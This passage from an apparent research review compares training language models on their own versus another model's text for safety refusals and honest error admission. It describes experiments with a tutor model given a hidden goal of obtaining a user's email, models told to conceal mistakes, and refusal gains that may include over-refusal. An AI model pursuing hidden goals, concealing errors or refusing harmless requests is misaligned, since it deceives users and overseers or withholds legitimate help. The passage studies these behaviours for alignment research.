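A looser filter that keeps a prompt if at least one of five responses is safe would discard fewer prompts. At a safe rate of α, it keeps a prompt with probability 1 − (1 − α)⁵, which is 97% when α is 50% and 23% when α is 5%. Adding an instruction to refuse also helps, and López-Ávila and colleagues filled some gaps with refusals the model had written for other prompts. None of these methods helps if the model can't write a suitable refusal at all.

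### A stricter source

Another model can supply responses missing from the target model's own output, but training on its text also changes the target model in other ways. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on the 40,000 SafeChain prompts, once with responses from the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model and once with safe responses from GPT-3.5. Both sources are outside models, but the larger DeepSeek model reasons in the same format as the target.

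| Measure | Before training | Responses from the larger DeepSeek model | Responses from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, StrongREJECT | 36.4% | 53.4% | 95.2% |
| Safe responses, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 61.2% | 96.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 83.4% | 83.6% | 79.4% |
| Difficult programming (LiveCodeBench) | 39.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% |

GPT-3.5's text may work better because it contains no reasoning, rather than because its refusals are better. When Jiang and colleagues made the untrained model skip its reasoning, its safe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. Training on GPT-3.5's text may have had much the same effect, which would also explain the loss in difficult programming. The advantage can't come from covering more prompts, since both datasets contain the same ones. The comparison did not include over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from refusing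 harmless requests too.

### When the target model has more to learn

The case for using another model's text is stronger when the target model still lacks general skills. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on about 10,000 examples, with reasoning written either by the model itself or by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They repeated the comparison after safety mid-training, an extra stage in which the base model learns from its own notes and reasoning about harmful and ordinary prompts.

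In the table, the number before each slash is the harmful-response rate, and the number after it is an average score for general ability. Both are averages over three mixtures of safety and general training data.

| Target model | Own text, no mid-training | Sonnet's text, no mid-training | Own text, after mid-training | Sonnet's text, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.7 / 51.6 | 20.8 / 60.4 | 9.2 / 61.3 | 11.9 / 59.9 |
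| Qwen3-4B | 11.4 / 63.7 | 26.2 / 69.0 | 5.9 / 75.0 | 9.4 / 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.1 / 72.3 | 12.6 / 77.8 | 3.9 / 78.4 | 6.7 / 78.0 |

Without mid-training, every model scored 5 to 9 points higher on ability when trained on Sonnet's text than on its own. After mid-training, the models' own text was better for both safety and ability, though the difference in ability was small. Sonnet's reasoning likely taught the base models skills they did not yet have, so it helped less once they had learned those skills.

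The safety results without mid-training are erratic. With safety examples alone, the smallest model had a harmful-response rate of 8.0% after training on Sonnet's text and 18.7% after training on its own. The middle model did worse with Sonnet's text (26.8%) than with its own (9.9%). The largest model's rate with Sonnet's text was 7.0%, so size doesn't explain the middle model's poor result, which may be partly chance.

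The self-written text also reflects outside judgment. When a model wrote its mid-training data, the prompt included a reference answer and a label marking the request as safe or unsafe, and a larger model then rejected poor results. The decision to refuse can thus come from outside while the model supplies the wording, which may fix missing refusals better than copying both from another model.

### Learning to admit someone else's errors

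In an experiment on honesty, training on another model's text changed behavior more broadly than training on the model's own text. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) studied self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on short dialogues. In each one, the model answers a factual question, the user asks whether the answer was truthful, and the model either admits an error or stands by a correct answer.

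To collect errors, the researchers had GPT-4.1 answer every question in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, ten times. They kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time, since a model has no errors of its own to admit on questions it always gets right. They built two training sets from the same 594 questions, one with wrong answers from GPT-4.1's own attempts and the other with wrong options it had not chosen in any of its ten attempts.

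The experiment varies only the source of the error. The questions, the dialogue format and the phrasing of the admission stay the same, so it doesn't compare an admission written by GPT-4.1 with one written by another model. The division between own and foreign errors is also slightly imprecise, because an answer the model gives 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never appearing in ten attempts.

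| Measure | Before training | Trained on own errors | Trained on foreign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under pressure to conceal | about 5 | 5 | 48 |
| Wrong answers on facts known before training | 0% or 9% | 11% | 48% |
| Rejects a foreign wrong answer | – | 89% | 89% |
| Rejects its own wrong answer | – | 47% | 27% |

Discrimination is the share of wrong answers that the model admits are wrong minus the share of correct answers that it says are wrong, in percentage points. For this test, the researchers inserted an answer into the model's turn and told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake. Even the untrained model readily admitted errors without this instruction, but only the model trained on another model's errors still did so fairly often with it.

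The difference was even larger on a more distant test, where the model acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address. The model trained on foreign errors almost always admitted the goal when asked directly, and it was the only one that reliably revealed the goal when asked open-ended questions.

The same training made the model much less factually reliable. It now gave wrong answers to 48% of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. This is probably because training makes the wrong answer more likely, along with the admission that follows it. Training on the model's own errors reinforces mistakes it already makes, whereas training on another model's errors teaches it new ones. Chaurasia and colleagues report that the method does not work without this step, and they recommend the version that uses another model's errors only for auditing,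 not for models meant for use.

The paper gives two error rates for the untrained model, essentially 0% in its summary and 9% in its results. The 0% would follow from how the questions were selected, while the 9% may come from asking the model the same questions again. Training on the model's own errors raised its error rate by 11 points from the first baseline or 2 points from the second. Training on another model's errors raised it far more from either baseline.

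### Two explanations that failed

Chaurasia and colleagues first considered whether GPT-4.1 believes its own mistakes, in which case training it to disown them would teach it little about admitting known errors. They measured belief in an answer as the share of attempts in which the model gave that answer, and built two sets of the model's own errors on equally difficult questions, with average beliefs of 0.13 and 0.65. The weakly believed errors should have worked better if belief were the obstacle, but training on either set gave nearly the same result on direct questions about the hidden goal, far below the result from training on another model's errors.

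This does not rule out a sharper effect when an answer's probability is near zero. The surprise of an answer, −ln p, is 0.43 at a probability of 0.65 and 2.0 at 0.13, but 6.9 at 0.001. Foreign errors may be much more surprising than even the weakly held ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an answer's source from the effect of its improbability.

Both trained models rejected 89% of foreign wrong answers. This is evidence against their second idea, that the model trained on its own errors had learned only to reject its own answers. If that were so, it would not have rejected the foreign ones.

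The researchers now hypothesize that reporting carries over when it agrees with what the model believes. The belief test results fit this poorly, because an admission agrees better with the model's beliefs when its belief in the error is 0.13 than when it is 0.65. Part of the advantage under pressure may come from the test itself, because the researchers inserted the wrong answers. That makes the test more like training on errors the model didn't make than training on its own. The inserted answers can't explain the tutoring results, where the model pursued the hidden goal in its own words.

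All of these results come from one closed model, GPT-4.1, and mostly from one random seed. The factual test used models trained on free-form answers, so the gain in honesty and the loss of knowledge may not have been measured on the same models. The closest equivalent experiment for refusal would train a model to retract a harmful answer and vary the source of that answer, whereas most refusal studies vary the source of the refusal.

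### Do models recognize their own text?

A difference between own and foreign text could matter more if the model processes them differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this with the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

which is high when many tokens are plausible. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06.

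G. and Lindsey had five chat models from different developers answer the same 20 questions, then measured each model's entropy as it read every model's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. One model writing more predictably than the others can't explain this, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's text. Overall, they report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text.

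That ratio does not hold for every model. The gap was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent in those with about 2 billion. Base models did not show it. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, it appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn, and preference training then extended it to text elsewhere. Fine-tuning on another model's refusals puts that model's text in the assistant's turn, where recognition appears first.

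"Recognition" here does not require the model to identify an author. Part of the effect depends on how surprising each new token is. If S is that surprise, −ln p, and H the entropy just before the token, then the relative change in entropy is roughly

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

A token that is more surprising than expected raises the entropy of the next prediction. When a token is exactly as surprising as expected (S = H), the first term is zero and the change in entropy is β. G. and Lindsey found that β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in chat format, so a model that reads its own unsurprising text in a chat becomes steadily more certain of its predictions. Steering activations toward high surprise also raised entropy, which shows that the model's internal measure of surprise helps cause the effect.

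Reporting that text came from elsewhere is a separate ability. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B whether they had inserted the start of its answer, its reply depended on how the topic it had been about to choose compared with the topic of the text, and not on their measure of surprise.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in behavior. They inserted text that argued against a model's stable preferences, such as preferring blockbuster games to independent ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where they appeared, and never labeled its own text as foreign. A foreign writing style mainly affected whether Claude models noticed the insertion, while a foreign preference mainly affected whether a model returned to its usual answer. Models rarely mentioned an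 insertion unless asked and often relied on incidental cues such as hidden formatting tags.

### Could a model treat foreign refusals as someone else's?

None of these recognition experiments trained a model on the foreign text. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned several models on a small Llama model's answers to everyday instructions, and some then did much worse on difficult mathematics. It also trained models on a mixture of their own answers and Llama's, with a different system-prompt label for each. The loss appeared only under Llama's label, so a model can learn another model's way of answering without using it everywhere.

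Two further results support this view. A small amount of training on the target model's own earlier answers usually restored its performance. When the training prompts included examples of Llama's answers, two of the four target models lost less ability, presumably because the prompt already accounted for Llama's style. Perplexity predicted the damage only weakly, which counts against improbable wording as the main cause.

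Training on labels about another model can also have the opposite result and teach a model to describe itself, at least when the two behave alike. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how their responses would change if part of the prompt were removed. The labels described an earlier version of the model or, in some experiments, a similar model from another family. When a KL penalty kept their behavior close to the original, the models learned to describe their own current behavior better than the behavior the labels described. In the refusal experiment, where the labels came from the earlier version, the trained model's predictions matched its own behavior in 63% of the cases where the two versions behaved differently. Without the penalty, the advantage disappeared.

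The honesty experiment had mixed results. The model trained on another model's errors admitted its own wrong answers less often, as if it had learned to admit only the other model's errors. But it was also the most likely to admit its own hidden goals.

Researchers could use the labels to test whether a model treats another model's refusals as someone else's behavior. They would train two copies of a large chat model on its own helpful answers under label A. Under label B, one copy would train on the model's own refusals and helpful answers, and the other on an outside model's responses to the same prompts. The two sets of refusals would need to match in length and in the reasons they give. If the model does treat outside refusals this way, both copies should refuse harmful requests under label B, but the copy trained on outside text should refuse fewer of them under label A.

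Training two more copies of the target could separate the effect of wording from that of content. One copy would train on the outside model's refusals rephrased by the target, and the other on the target's refusals rephrased by the outside model. If refusal stays confined to label B whenever the training text has the outside model's wording, style is responsible. The tests should include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a copy that refuses everything under both labels would seem to have adopted the behavior as its own. Each condition would also need several training runs, because the random seed alone can noticeably change over-refusal.
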